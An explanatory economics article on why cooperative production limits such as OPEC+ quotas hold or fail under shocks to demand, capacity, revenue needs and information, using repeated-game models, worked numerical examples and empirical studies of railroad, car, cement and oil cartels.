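# Stability of cooperative production limits under sudden shifts in payoffs

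## Why producers agree to limit output and why each is tempted to exceed the limit

Cooperative production limits are agreements under which several producers of the same good each make less than they otherwise would. Selling less in total keeps the price up, and if the price rises far enough, every producer earns more. Oil-exporting states have run the best-known agreements. Manufacturers have run many others, often in secret because competition law forbids them, and researchers have more recently proposed similar limits on the computing power used to train AI systems. Courts usually don't enforce these agreements, so they last only while members find compliance worthwhile. A sudden change in prices, costs or prospects can therefore end an agreement that had recently looked secure.

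A production limit is an agreed ceiling on what the members of a group may produce, and a quota is one member's share of it. Economists call the group a cartel, whether its members are firms or states. One current example is OPEC+, which consists of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, Russia and other producers. On 1 November 2026, seven of its members kept their combined ceiling for December at 31.01 million barrels a day, as Akpan (2026) reported in *OPEC+ holds December oil output steady to support market stability*. Saudi Arabia's quota was 10.478 million barrels a day, Russia's was 9.949 million, and Oman's was the smallest at 841,000.

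Defection means exceeding one's quota while the others keep to theirs. A member that withdraws instead leaves the agreement openly, as the United Arab Emirates left OPEC in May 2026. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026) distinguishes a country's quota from the capacity it could sustain, the baseline negotiators use to calculate the quota, and the oil it actually pumps. According to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026), most Gulf members were producing well below their targets that autumn because the Iran war had disrupted their exports, so their low output did not reflect restraint.

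A new cartel has to divide the reduced output among its members, stop them from cheating and keep outsiders from entering the market. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) observe in *What Determines Cartel Success?* that cheating has dominated the theoretical literature. A small numerical example shows why cheating is a problem.

### A market with two producers

Suppose two producers sell an identical good that costs nothing to make, and the price of a unit equals 24 minus their total output. If one owner ran both businesses, they would produce 12 units, sell them at 12 each and earn 144, the highest possible combined profit. The two producers can achieve the same total by agreeing to quotas of 6 units each, which earn them 72 each.

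If one producer keeps to its quota of 6 units and the other makes x units, the price will be 18 − x and the second producer will earn x(18 − x). These earnings are highest at x = 9, where the price drops to 9 and the defector earns 81. Its partner earns 54. The defector has gained 9 by exceeding its quota, and its partner has lost 18.

Without an agreement, each producer makes the amount that earns it the most given what the other makes. If one makes y, the other's best output is (24 − y)/2, so both are producing their best output only when each makes 8. The price is then 8 and each earns 64. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither producer could earn more by changing only its own output.

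| Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 (both keep their quotas) | 12 | 72 and 72 |
| 9 and 6 (best defection) | 9 | 81 and 54 |
| 8 and 6 | 10 | 80 and 60 |
| 8 and 8 (no agreement) | 8 | 64 and 64 |

A single round of this market is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines this as a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect, and defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. If the producers can make only 6 or 8, these payoffs are 80, 72, 64 and 60. Making 8 instead of 6 raises a producer's payoff from 72 to 80 if the partner makes 6, and from 60 to 64 if the partner makes 8. Each producer therefore does better with 8 whatever the other does, so both end up with 64 when both could have had 72.

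If the producers can choose any output, the best reply to an output of 6 becomes 9 instead of 8. But 8 and 8 is still the only pair of outputs at which neither producer would gain by changing its own output, so the quotas still fail if the producers choose outputs only once.

### Repetition and the compliance condition

Producers usually interact more than once. In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation every period, so each can respond next period to what the others do now. How much those future responses matter depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit next period. δ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a more patient player.

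The discount factor δ is lower when the interest rate is higher, the time between rounds is longer, or the relationship is more likely to end. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, write δ as e^(−rτ), where r is the interest rate and τ is the length of a period. Around 1950, in comments on an early experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash pointed out that a fixed probability of stopping after each round works like a fixed interest rate.

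Suppose that both producers keep to 6 units until someone defects, and that both make 8 in every round after that. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger, since the punishment never ends. A producer thinking of defecting compares two amounts. The gain is 81 − 72 = 9, and comes once. The loss is 72 − 64 = 8 in every later round, which is worth 8δ + 8δ² + 8δ³ + … today, or 8δ/(1 − δ). Compliance pays if

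9 ≤ 8δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

Under this compliance condition, the one-time gain from defection must not exceed the discounted future loss it brings. At δ = 0.5 the future loss is worth 8, slightly less than the gain of 9, so the agreement fails. At δ = 0.9 the loss is worth 72, eight times the gain. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9* derives the same threshold for the same market in smaller units. The threat of punishment is credible because, once cooperation has ended, producing 8 is each producer's best reply to the other producing 8, so neither loses anything further by carrying it out.

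A threshold of 0.53 is easy to meet if members discount future profits only because of interest. At 5 percent a year, a round would have to last about 13 years before δ fell that far. Doubts about the agreement's survival are a more serious threat, because if members give it less than a 53 percent chance of lasting into the next round, the condition fails even at an interest rate of zero.

### Tighter quotas, harsher punishments, more members

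The gain of 9 is one case of a general formula. Let the price be A − Q, where Q is total output and A, the demand intercept, is the price at which buyers would take nothing at all. Let both producers have the quota q. If one complies, the other's best output is (A − q)/2, which earns (A − q)²/4. Compliance would have earned it q(A − 2q). The difference is

(A − q)²/4 − q(A − 2q) = (A² − 6Aq + 9q²)/4 = (A − 3q)²/4.

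With A = 24 and q = 6 this gives 36/4 = 9, as before. The gain disappears at q = A/3, the output producers choose without any agreement, and it grows with the square of the distance from that point. (If q is above A/3 the formula still holds, but the profitable deviation is then to produce less than the quota, which no partner would mind.)

Because of the square, loosening the quotas modestly makes defection much less tempting. With quotas of 7, each producer earns 70, only 2 less than the maximum, while the gain from defection falls from 9 to 2.25 and the required δ from 0.53 to 0.27. Members who are too impatient for the ideal quotas may therefore still be able to sustain looser ones. MIT OpenCourseWare's chapter *Application: Implicit Cartels* derives the tightest quotas that a given discount factor can support. At δ = 0.5, quotas of 6 just fail, but quotas of about 6.12 hold and barely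 reduce each producer's profit.

Members can also choose a harsher punishment. In one from the MIT OpenCourseWare problem set, expressed in the units used here, both producers make 9 for a single round, earning 54 each, and then settle at 8. This lowers the required δ to about 0.39, but it makes the punisher poorer along with the offender. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that if punishing one player hurts the others, they may all prefer to renegotiate and drop the punishment. A member who expects this has less to fear from defecting. The same objection applies to the plain grim trigger, since both producers would rather return to earning 72 than stay at 64 forever. Farrell and Maskin show that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain.

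Output limits are harder to sustain in a larger cartel because each member has a smaller share of the joint profit to protect and more partners whose restraint it can exploit. If n equal producers share the 12 units and punish a defection in the same permanent way, the required δ is (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n). This is 0.53 for two producers, 0.70 for seven and 0.85 for twenty-one, and it approaches 1 as the group grows.

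### What the folk theorem establishes

The grim trigger result belongs to a family called the folk theorem, because the idea circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Friedman (1971) gave the version closest to the example in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. If an outcome gives every player more than the one-round equilibrium does, sufficiently patient players can sustain it by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently. In the two-producer market, this covers any division of the 144 that gives each producer more than 64.

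In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) went much further, proving that patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives everyone more than a minimum payoff. This minimum is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Here it is a profit of zero, since either producer can flood the market with 24 units and drive the price to zero. After a breach, both producers flood the market for a set number of rounds and then return to the agreed outputs. If either fails to take part, the punishment restarts. Even a profit split of 130 to 14 can be sustained this way. With three or more players, the proof requires that payoffs can vary independently enough for the group to reward those who carried out a punishment.

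All of this depends on there being no known last round. Suppose the agreement expires after round ten. In round ten, neither producer has any future cooperation to protect, so both make 8. In round nine, both know that complying won't improve the outcome of round ten, so they make 8 again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so neither producer ever complies. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* credits the chain-store paradox to Reinhard Selten's 1978 work and applies its logic to the prisoner's dilemma.

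Fudenberg and Maskin note that cooperation can survive a fixed end if the one-round game has several equilibria, because players can then make the choice among them depend on earlier conduct. It can also survive if each player suspects, even slightly, that the other will honour the agreement until someone breaks it, rather than act purely on calculation. The two-producer market has only one equilibrium, so only the second condition can hold there. Real people also may not reason so far ahead. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in 1950, the players did not settle into constant defection, and Nash doubted that anyone could reason backwards through a hundred moves.

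The larger limitation of the folk theorem is that it allows too many outcomes to predict which will occur. When δ is 0.9, quotas of 6 can hold, but so can quotas of 7, or a pattern in which both producers make 8 in every round and never cooperate. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that theory cannot settle in advance whether the profits of collusion or the temptation to cheat will prevail, and that the success of cartels is an empirical question. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) supports this conclusion with pooled experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was more common where an equilibrium could support it, but this alone did not lead most people to cooperate.

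The compliance condition predicts the decline of cooperation more reliably than its survival. An earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that where no equilibrium could support cooperation, it declined to low levels as players gained experience. A shock that breaks the condition is therefore a fairly good reason to expect cooperation to decline.

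### What a shock can change

Levenstein and Suslow describe one account of cartel failure in which members form the cartel expecting the compliance condition to hold, but an unforeseen shock later violates it. A shock can do this in four ways, and a single event may do so in more than one.

A shock can change today's gain from defection. If A jumps from 24 to 30 while the quotas stay at 6, the gain rises from 9 to 36, though whether the limit holds then depends largely on how long the higher demand lasts. A shock can also change the future loss from defection. Suppose members learn that new outside producers will soon halve the benefit of cooperating, from 8 a round to 4. Today's gain is still 9, but the required δ rises from 0.53 to 0.69.

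Patience can change even when the market does not. A member close to bankruptcy needs cash now and may not be around for the punishment, so its δ can drop below the threshold while its partners' δ stays the same. Finally, a shock can change what members can observe. The calculations above assume that everyone sees a defection after one round. If it goes unnoticed for two, the defector collects its 9 twice before the punishment starts, and the required δ rises to 0.73. Members who can see only the price also risk punishing a partner who complied.

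## Shocks that every member can see

Some shocks are visible to all members at once, such as a published fall in orders or the closing of a shipping route. Nobody mistakes such a shock for cheating, so it threatens the agreement only if it breaks the compliance condition. That depends less on the shock's size than on how it changes today's profits relative to later ones. A large shock that changes both in the same proportion leaves the agreement as stable as before, while a smaller one that changes only one of them can end it.

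### Three changes in demand

If the two producers from the earlier example have a discount factor of δ = 0.6, one unit of profit in every later round is worth δ/(1 − δ) = 1.5 today. For any demand intercept A, the quotas that maximise combined profit (the joint-profit quotas) are A/4 each, and a producer gains A²/64 by defecting from them. Each producer earns A²/8 a round with the agreement and A²/9 without it, so losing the agreement costs it A²/72 a round. At A = 24, the gain is 9 and the future loss is 8 × 1.5 = 12, so the quotas hold.

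If A rises to 30 for a single round and everyone knows it will then return to 24, the quotas that maximize joint profit rise to 7.5 and the gain from defection rises to 14.06. The future loss is still 12, because it depends only on later rounds, so quotas of 7.5 fail. To keep the agreement stable, the producers must loosen the quotas until the gain is no more than 12. Solving (30 − 3q)²/4 = 12 gives quotas of about 7.7, at which each producer earns 112.4 instead of 112.5.

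If demand rises to 30 permanently and the quotas rise with it, the gain is again 14.06, but the future loss grows to 12.5 × 1.5 = 18.75. Both sides of the compliance condition are proportional to A², so A² cancels and the required δ is 9/17 at any level of demand. A permanent change in demand therefore does not make the agreement less stable. The same is true of a permanent change in production costs that affects both producers equally. If each unit costs c to make, A − c replaces A.

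In the last case, demand is still 24, but the producers learn that it will fall to 18 next round and stay there. Today's gain from defection is still 9, but each later round of cooperation will be worth only 4.5, so the future loss drops from 12 to 6.75. Each producer now does better by defecting, even though today's price and profits are unchanged. Once demand has fallen, the agreement can hold again because the gain shrinks to 5.06. The agreement is therefore at risk in the round between the news and the fall, when quotas of about 6.3 would sustain it.

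| Demand intercept | Gain today | Future loss | Do joint-profit quotas hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 throughout | 9 | 12 | Yes |
| 30 for this round only | 14.06 | 12 | No |
| 30 from now on | 14.06 | 18.75 | Yes |
| 30 from next round on | 9 | 18.75 | Yes |
| 18 for this round only | 5.06 | 12 | Yes |
| 18 from now on | 5.06 | 6.75 | Yes |
| 18 from next round on | 9 | 6.75 | No |

In both of the failing cases, the current round is unusually profitable compared with later ones. A one-round rise of just 16 percent is enough to break the joint-profit quotas, and so is news of a permanent fall of just 14 percent.

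### Price wars during booms

The one-round boom is the central case in Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*. Rotemberg and Saloner argued that price wars break out in booms, not in recessions as economists had commonly believed.

They assume that identical firms compete over an unlimited number of rounds. Demand in each round is random and independent of demand in earlier rounds. All firms observe it before they choose their prices or outputs, and afterwards they observe one another's choices. If a firm defects, the firms stop cooperating and compete permanently. Since high demand today does not help predict demand tomorrow, the expected future loss from defecting is the same in every round, while the gain usually grows with demand.

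The result is strongest when firms set prices and each unit costs the same to make. The derivation is in an earlier version, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*. If N firms share the market equally, a firm that slightly undercuts the others wins all the customers and earns almost N times its normal profit, a gain of about N − 1 times that profit. If the future loss from defecting is K, a firm's normal profit can't exceed K/(N − 1) without tempting it to defect. When demand is weak, monopoly profits are below this cap and the firms charge the monopoly price. When demand is strong enough that monopoly profits would exceed the cap, the firms cut the price to keep profits from rising above it.

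The cut can be so large that buyers pay less in a boom than in normal times. Suppose the two producers set prices instead of outputs, A is equally likely to be 24 or 30 in each round, and δ is 0.52. In rounds with A = 24, they can charge the monopoly price of 12. In rounds with A = 30, the monopoly price would be 15, but the highest price they can sustain is about 7.6.

Rotemberg and Saloner call this joint price cut a price war, although no firm has defected and the firms are cutting the price to preserve their agreement. They also consider a cruder cartel that can choose only between the monopoly price and open competition. Its price collapses once demand passes a certain level, which is closer to what most people mean by a price war.

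The boom effect is weaker when firms choose outputs, as members of a production limit do. With straight-line demand, the temptation to defect still grows in a boom, but the price rises too, though by less than the monopoly price. In the running example, a one-round jump to A = 30 raises the price from 12 to 14.6, when a monopolist would charge 15. A one-round jump to 48 raises it to 20.6, when a monopolist would charge 24. The effect is common in quantity agreements but not universal. Rotemberg and Saloner give a counterexample, with a differently shaped demand curve, in which higher demand makes defection less tempting.

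### Railroads, cars and cement

Rotemberg and Saloner looked for their effect in three industries. The first was the railroad cartel that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s. Robert Porter had estimated how far its members departed from the agreement each year. Rail shipments were highest in the three years when members departed from it most, but low prices could have attracted the extra customers. Rotemberg and Saloner therefore used two influences on demand that the railroads did not control. One was the number of days after 1 April that the Straits of Mackinac stayed closed, which stopped grain from travelling by lake. The other was the size of the national grain harvest.

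| Year | Estimated departure from the agreement | Days lake route closed | Grain harvest (1884 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 35 | 91 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 69 | 69 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 35 | 90 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 58 | 88 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 58 | 100 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 61 | 101 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 50 | 95 |

The lake route was closed longest in 1881 and 1885, the two worst years for the cartel. It was closed for the same length of time in 1883 and 1884, but only 1884 had a price war. Rotemberg and Saloner attribute the difference to the smaller harvest of 1883. That explanation fits 1881 poorly, because that year had the smallest harvest of all. The pattern is suggestive at best, since there are only seven annual observations and two possible explanations. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the same cartel and found some support for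 a rival theory, in which price wars start because members cannot tell weak demand from cheating.

Both railroad wars began around January, months before anyone could know how late the lakes would open. Rotemberg and Saloner suspect that the railroads judged this from the thickness of the ice. A railroad that expected a price war in spring had less future cooperation to lose, so it had reason to cut prices at once. The mechanism is the same as in the news case above, with an expected breakdown of the cartel in place of an expected fall in demand.

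The second industry was American car manufacturing. Production rose 45 percent in 1955 and fell 44 percent the year after. Timothy Bresnahan had found that a model of competitive pricing fitted 1955, while a model of collusion fitted 1954 and 1956. The economy shrank 1 percent in 1954, grew 7 percent in 1955 and grew 2 percent in 1956. The timing matches the theory, but this is a single episode.

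Rotemberg and Saloner chose cement because a leading textbook had named it as an industry whose price agreements broke down in recessions. In annual data from 1947 to 1981, they found the reverse. When economic growth was one percentage point faster, the price of cement relative to other prices grew 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more slowly. This relative price rose in the recession years 1954 and 1958 and fell in the recoveries that followed. However, if cement prices were slow to change, they would also fall relative to other prices that rose faster in a boom, with or without collusion.

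A broader test also suggested that collusion is harder to sustain when demand is high. In *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen (1986) studied 312 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1981. They focused on 39 that sold to other producers, were dominated by a few large sellers and earned high margins, because collusion seemed most likely there. In these industries, a 10-point rise in the share of manufacturing capacity in use slowed price growth by about 1.3 percentage points. In similar industries with low margins, the same rise increased price growth by about 1 point, though that estimate was imprecise.

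The direction of the effect matches Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction, but the effect is small. A collapse from monopoly pricing to ordinary competition could have cut prices by about 40 percent in a typical concentrated industry, but prices in only two of the 39 industries ever fell by more than 20 percent relative to manufacturing prices overall. Domowitz and colleagues also found that prices in the high-margin group generally adjusted more slowly, which may explain part of the pattern. Annual data would miss short price wars. On this evidence, collusive industries may hold their prices down a little in booms, but booms do not regularly destroy collusion.

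### When demand is rising or falling

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, demand is drawn independently each round, so it will probably fall after a boom. Most real booms and slumps last for a while. Rotemberg and Saloner recognised this problem and noted that firms might collude during a boom if they knew that future demand would also be high.

Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, replaced the random draws with a regular demand cycle that firms can foresee. The gain from defection is still greatest when demand is highest, but collusion is hardest to sustain when demand is falling, because firms then have less future profit to lose in a price war. At the same level of demand, the price is therefore lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

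In the running example, suppose A cycles through 18, 24, 30 and 24, with δ at 0.6 and joint-profit quotas in every round. The gain from defection is 9 both times the intercept is 24, but the future loss is 14.2 on the way up, because the most profitable round comes next, and only 10.7 on the way down. The quotas fail first at the peak, where the gain is 14.06 and the future loss is 11.2. Haltiwanger and Harrington count the peak as the start of the recession, since demand falls from there. Much of the apparent conflict between their result and "price wars during booms" comes from different definitions of a boom.

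Kandori (1991) showed in *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms* that the boom result still holds when demand in one round is related to demand in the next, provided the firms' patience and number satisfy a certain relationship. *Kandori (1991)*, a short commentary on the article by yyasuda (2005), explains the two cases where this happens. In the first, the N firms are only just patient enough to collude, with δ slightly above (N − 1)/N. They then hold profits at the same modest level in every round, so the future loss is the same whatever demand is today. In the second, a large number of firms are extremely patient. They care mainly about long-run average demand, which today's level barely affects.

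Bagwell and Staiger (1997), in *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, combined the two results in one model. Demand switches at random between phases of fast and slow growth. Collusive prices tend to be higher in the fast phase if fast growth tends to continue, and lower if it tends to reverse. Rotemberg and Saloner's shocks are brief disturbances within these longer phases, so a sudden surge in orders can tempt members to defect even during a long expansion that makes their agreement safer overall.

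Members' expectations about future demand therefore matter more than its current level. Afrouzi (2018), in *Endogenous Firm Competition and Cyclicality of Markups*, makes this argument for markups, the amount by which prices exceed costs. In standard models of the business cycle, output starts to fall back towards normal as soon as a boom begins, so firms in a boom always expect decline. This is why economists came to associate collusion with lower markups in booms. In real economies, output usually keeps rising for some time after a shock, and collusive markups should rise while it does. Khan and Strathearn (2018), in *Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle*, likewise find more collusion in booms when firms choose outputs and demand is persistent.

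### When capacity is limited

The models so far let a defector produce as much as it likes, but real producers are limited by the capacity of their wells, mines or factories. Staiger and Wolak (1992), in *Collusive Pricing with Capacity Constraints in the Presence of Demand Uncertainty*, added such limits to the Rotemberg–Saloner model and found that the temptation to defect became strongest when demand was low. In a boom, a firm near full capacity gains little by defecting because it has little extra to sell. In a slump, idle capacity lets it expand a great deal. If there is only a little idle capacity, firms lower prices together and market shares stay stable. If there is a lot, Staiger and Wolak expect firms to undercut one another and market shares to become unstable.

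Capacity limits also weaken punishment, because firms already producing near capacity cannot flood the market. Suppose neither of the two producers can make more than 8 units, with δ still at 0.6. At A = 24, a defector can now raise its output only from 6 to 8, for a gain of 8. In a one-round boom with A = 30, it can raise its output only from 7.5 to 8, and the boom no longer threatens cooperation because the gain is just 3.5 against a future loss of 12.

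With capacity limits, news of a permanent boom threatens the agreement, whereas without them it made the agreement safer. If A will be 30 from the next round on, two producers running at full capacity will together sell 16 units at a price of 14 and earn 112 each, compared with 112.5 each under perfect cooperation. If the agreement collapsed, each would therefore lose at most 0.5 a round, or 0.75 in total, while defecting today gains 8.

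Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, studied firms that set prices over a foreseeable demand cycle and found that the hardest time to collude depends on whether their capacity is above or below a critical level. Below it, collusion is hardest while demand is rising, because the coming shortage of spare capacity will soften any price war. If capacity is above that level, collusion is hardest once demand has started to fall, as Haltiwanger and Harrington found. In her numerical examples where a shock adds a fixed amount to demand, collusion was easiest to sustain at the critical level, where it required a δ of about 0.58. Firms with less capacity could not punish defection enough, and firms with more were too tempted to defect.

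Fabra takes capacity as given, but firms decide how much to build. In Knittel and Lepore (2006), *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, two firms choose capacity first and then compete on price. If capacity is cheap, they build more than they need and hold the excess as a threat. Prices are then generally higher when demand is rising than when it is falling. If capacity is expensive, they build little, the threat is weak when demand is growing, and the pattern reverses. In their numerical examples, expensive capacity also made full collusion harder, raising the δ needed for monopoly prices throughout the cycle from about 0.64 with the cheapest capacity to about 0.94 with the most expensive.

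Observers would therefore need to know how much spare capacity members have, and how quickly they could add more, to tell whether good or bad news endangers an actual production limit. Knittel and Lepore found that their results still held when firms could change their capacity later, as long as the change took enough time and carried a fixed cost.

### States that need the revenue

Each of these models assumes that members value every unit of profit equally. But a government that pays salaries and subsidies out of oil revenue may value an extra dollar much more when revenue is low. This would help to explain why many economists still associate price wars with slumps. In *Country Cartels*, Bernhardt and Rastad (2014) cite a survey in which most of the 113 experts made this association, and they point out that OPEC's two largest production wars came when demand was very low.

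The model has two countries that face the same kind of straight-line demand as the two producers here. Each country must pay a fixed cost every round and cares about the benefit its citizens get from the money that remains. Each extra dollar adds to that benefit, but by less than the one before. The countries neither save nor borrow, so they spend exactly what they earn each round.

Suppose each producer in the running example is a state with fixed costs of 36 a round, and its benefit is the square root of the money left after those costs. At A = 24, the state has 36 left if it complies and 45 if it defects, so defecting raises its benefit from 6 to 6.71. At A = 18, it has 4.5 left if it complies and 9.56 if it defects. Defecting brings in less extra money than at A = 24, but it more than doubles what the state has to spend.

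| Demand intercept | Gain in profit | Gain in benefit, fixed costs of 36 | Gain in benefit, no fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.06 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| 24 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 14.06 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

With fixed costs, the temptation is greatest in the slump, smallest in normal times and somewhat higher in the boom. Bernhardt and Rastad prove that this U-shape requires both fixed costs and a state that does not value every dollar equally. Without fixed costs, the temptation rises steadily with demand, as the last column shows. If the state values every dollar equally, fixed costs do not affect its choice. Bernhardt and Rastad also prove that the temptation grows faster as bad times get worse than as good times get better.

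When members need money more, they also have more to lose from a price war, which helps the agreement hold. Suppose the three demand levels are equally likely in every round. At δ = 0.42, the future loss is worth about 0.86 in units of benefit, so the joint-profit quotas hold at 24 and 30 but fail at 18. At δ = 0.6, the future loss is about 1.8, and the quotas hold at all three levels. If demand stayed at 18 permanently, open competition would leave each state with nothing after its fixed costs, and at δ = 0.6 the future loss would be worth 3.2, compared with a gain of 0.97 from defecting. In this model, the need for revenue endangers the agreement mainly when the slump is temporary and members are impatient. A government with large financial reserves could also draw on them instead of defecting, but the model rules this out.

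Bernhardt and Rastad suggest that a cartel of unequal states should let the needier ones have a larger share of output in bad times. Saudi Arabia and Venezuela fit this idea. Saudi Arabia earned $1,789 per person from exports other than oil, and Venezuela $127. From 1965 to 2009, Saudi Arabia's share of OPEC production (leaving out Iraq) was about 0.16 percentage points smaller for each dollar lower the real oil price had been the year before, while Venezuela's was about 0.08 points larger. Other members fit less well. Kuwait is rich but had a larger share when prices were low, and Nigeria is much poorer but had a smaller one. Bernhardt and Rastad call any explanation of these patterns speculative.

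## Shocks that members cannot tell from cheating

When the price falls, demand may have weakened for everyone, or a member may have secretly sold more than its quota. If members can't tell which has happened, punishing every fall leads to price wars even when no one has cheated, while ignoring falls encourages cheating. An agreement can therefore fail because its members' information gets worse, even if the profits from complying and defecting stay the same.

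### Secret price cuts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated policing a cartel as an information problem. A member gains little from an open price cut, because the others match it, but it profits from a secret cut until they discover it. Buyers talk, so the risk of discovery grows with the number who receive the discount. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one discount, it has a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one of 100 and is almost certain to hear about at least one of 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cheats to offer discounts to a few large buyers and charge small ones the agreed price.

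Rivals usually have to infer a secret price cut from the customers they lose, some of whom would have left anyway. In one of Stigler's cases, ten sellers have ten buyers each, and nine buyers in ten normally stay with their seller. One seller could take enough business from each rival to raise its own sales by about 5 percent without arousing suspicion, for a total gain of about 50 percent from all nine. If the rivals compared their records, it could gain only about 29 percent in total.

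More observations also help members tell bad luck from cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to deciding whether a die is loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds but loses 20 may just be unlucky, since that happens about 8 percent of the time in a fair game. A player who loses 400 of 1,000 rounds at the same odds can be sure something is wrong. But a cartel that waits for 1,000 rounds lets the cheat keep its profits in the meantime.

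Stigler thought the best protection was to fix each member's market share, inspect output, and make members who sold too much compensate those who sold too little, so that members would gain nothing from secret price cuts. Legal cartels often used this method, but illegal ones had reason to avoid it because it left traces in their records. His evidence that poor information encourages cheating was thin. Among eight steel products in 1939, discounts from list prices tended to be larger where the prices buyers paid varied more. He called his results fairly favourable to the theory but not strong support for it.

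### Price wars without cheating

Stigler explained how members might detect cheating, but not how they should respond to evidence that is never conclusive. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) worked out a rule that lets a cartel survive when its members have only such evidence.

In the model, firms choose outputs, as members of a production limit do. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not the other firms' outputs. Demand varies at random from round to round and no firm observes it directly, so a low price could come from weak demand or from excess production. The firms agree in advance on a trigger price and on the length of a price war. They keep to their quotas until the price falls below the trigger. Every firm then produces what it would without an agreement (8 units in the running example) for the agreed number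 of rounds, regardless of the price, before returning to its quota.

A firm that exceeds its quota earns more today but makes a price war more likely. If the firms choose the trigger price and the length of the war well, the extra risk outweighs the extra profit and no firm cheats. Price wars still break out, because weak demand alone sometimes pushes the price below the trigger.

Green and Porter showed that a working cartel can produce a sudden price collapse followed by a recovery, and that such price wars may hold the cartel together. Economists had usually interpreted this pattern as a cartel breaking down and re-forming, or as an attempt to drive off a new competitor. Some had concluded that authorities could leave such markets alone because competition was already defeating the cartels.

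They acknowledged that their model suits few industries, because it requires that conditions be stable over time and that firms have no way to single out a suspect. A lower price hurts firms that kept to the agreement as much as those that cheated.

### How long a price war must last

Suppose random demand multiplies the price in the two-producer market by a factor that averages 1. The earlier profits then become averages: 72 for each producer when both comply, 81 for one that defects while its partner complies, and 64 for each during a price war. To keep the algebra short, each producer chooses only between its quota of 6 and the best defection of 9. Let α be the probability of a low price when both comply, β the probability of a low price when one defects, and T the number of rounds in a price war.

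Let G be the value today of a working agreement, over and above the 64 a round that each producer would earn without one. At the start of a price war the producers must wait T rounds to get this surplus back, so it is worth only δᵀG. A low price this round therefore costs each producer

L = δ(1 − δᵀ)G.

A round of cooperation brings 8 more than a round without an agreement, and there is a probability α that it ends in a low price. So

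G = 8 + δG − αL, which gives G = 8/(1 − δ + αδ(1 − δᵀ)).

Defection brings in an extra 9 now and raises the probability of a price war from α to β. Compliance pays if

(β − α)L ≥ 9.

With δ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and β = 0.6, a three-round price war gives G = 64.3 and L = 15.7. Defection raises the probability of losing L by 0.5, so the expected loss is 7.8, which is too small to deter defection. A four-round war gives G = 61.1 and L = 18.9, so the expected loss rises to 9.5. That is large enough, which makes four rounds the shortest effective price war.

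| Length of price war | Expected cost of defecting, α = 10% | Expected cost of defecting, α = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 rounds | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 rounds | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 rounds | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Permanent | 18.9 | 5.8 |

This deterrence lowers both producers' profits even though neither ever cheats. On average they cooperate for ten rounds and then fight a price war for four, so they are at war 29 percent of the time. The agreement is worth as much to each of them as a steady 70.1 a round, compared with the 72 each would earn if they could see each other's output. A permanent war would also deter defection, but it would reduce the agreement's value to 68.2 a round.

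If a low price follows compliance 30 percent of the time, even a permanent war costs a defector only 5.8. To deter defection, L would have to be 9/(0.6 − 0.3) = 30. But producers who comply would then lose 0.3 × 30 = 9 a round on average through undeserved price wars. That would leave them 72 − 9 = 63, which is less than the 64 they can earn with no agreement at all. More generally, the agreement needs

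72 − 9α/(β − α) > 64, which means β > 2.125α.

A low price must be more than about twice as likely after defection as after compliance. The discount factor does not appear in this condition, so patience cannot make up for evidence that is too weak.

A sudden rise in the volatility of demand can therefore end an agreement without changing anyone's average profits. If β stays at 0.6 and δ at 0.9, the shortest price war that deters cheating grows from four rounds when α is 10 percent to twelve when it is 20 percent. Above about 22 percent, no price war, however long, deters cheating.

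Looser quotas can help here too. At quotas of 7, where the gain from defecting is only 2.25, a three-round war would be enough to deter defection if the probabilities stayed at 30 and 60 percent, and the agreement would be worth 67.5 a round. A defector would exceed its quota by 1.5 units instead of 3, so defection would be harder to detect from the price. The quotas could still hold if defection led to a low price at least 46 percent of the time.

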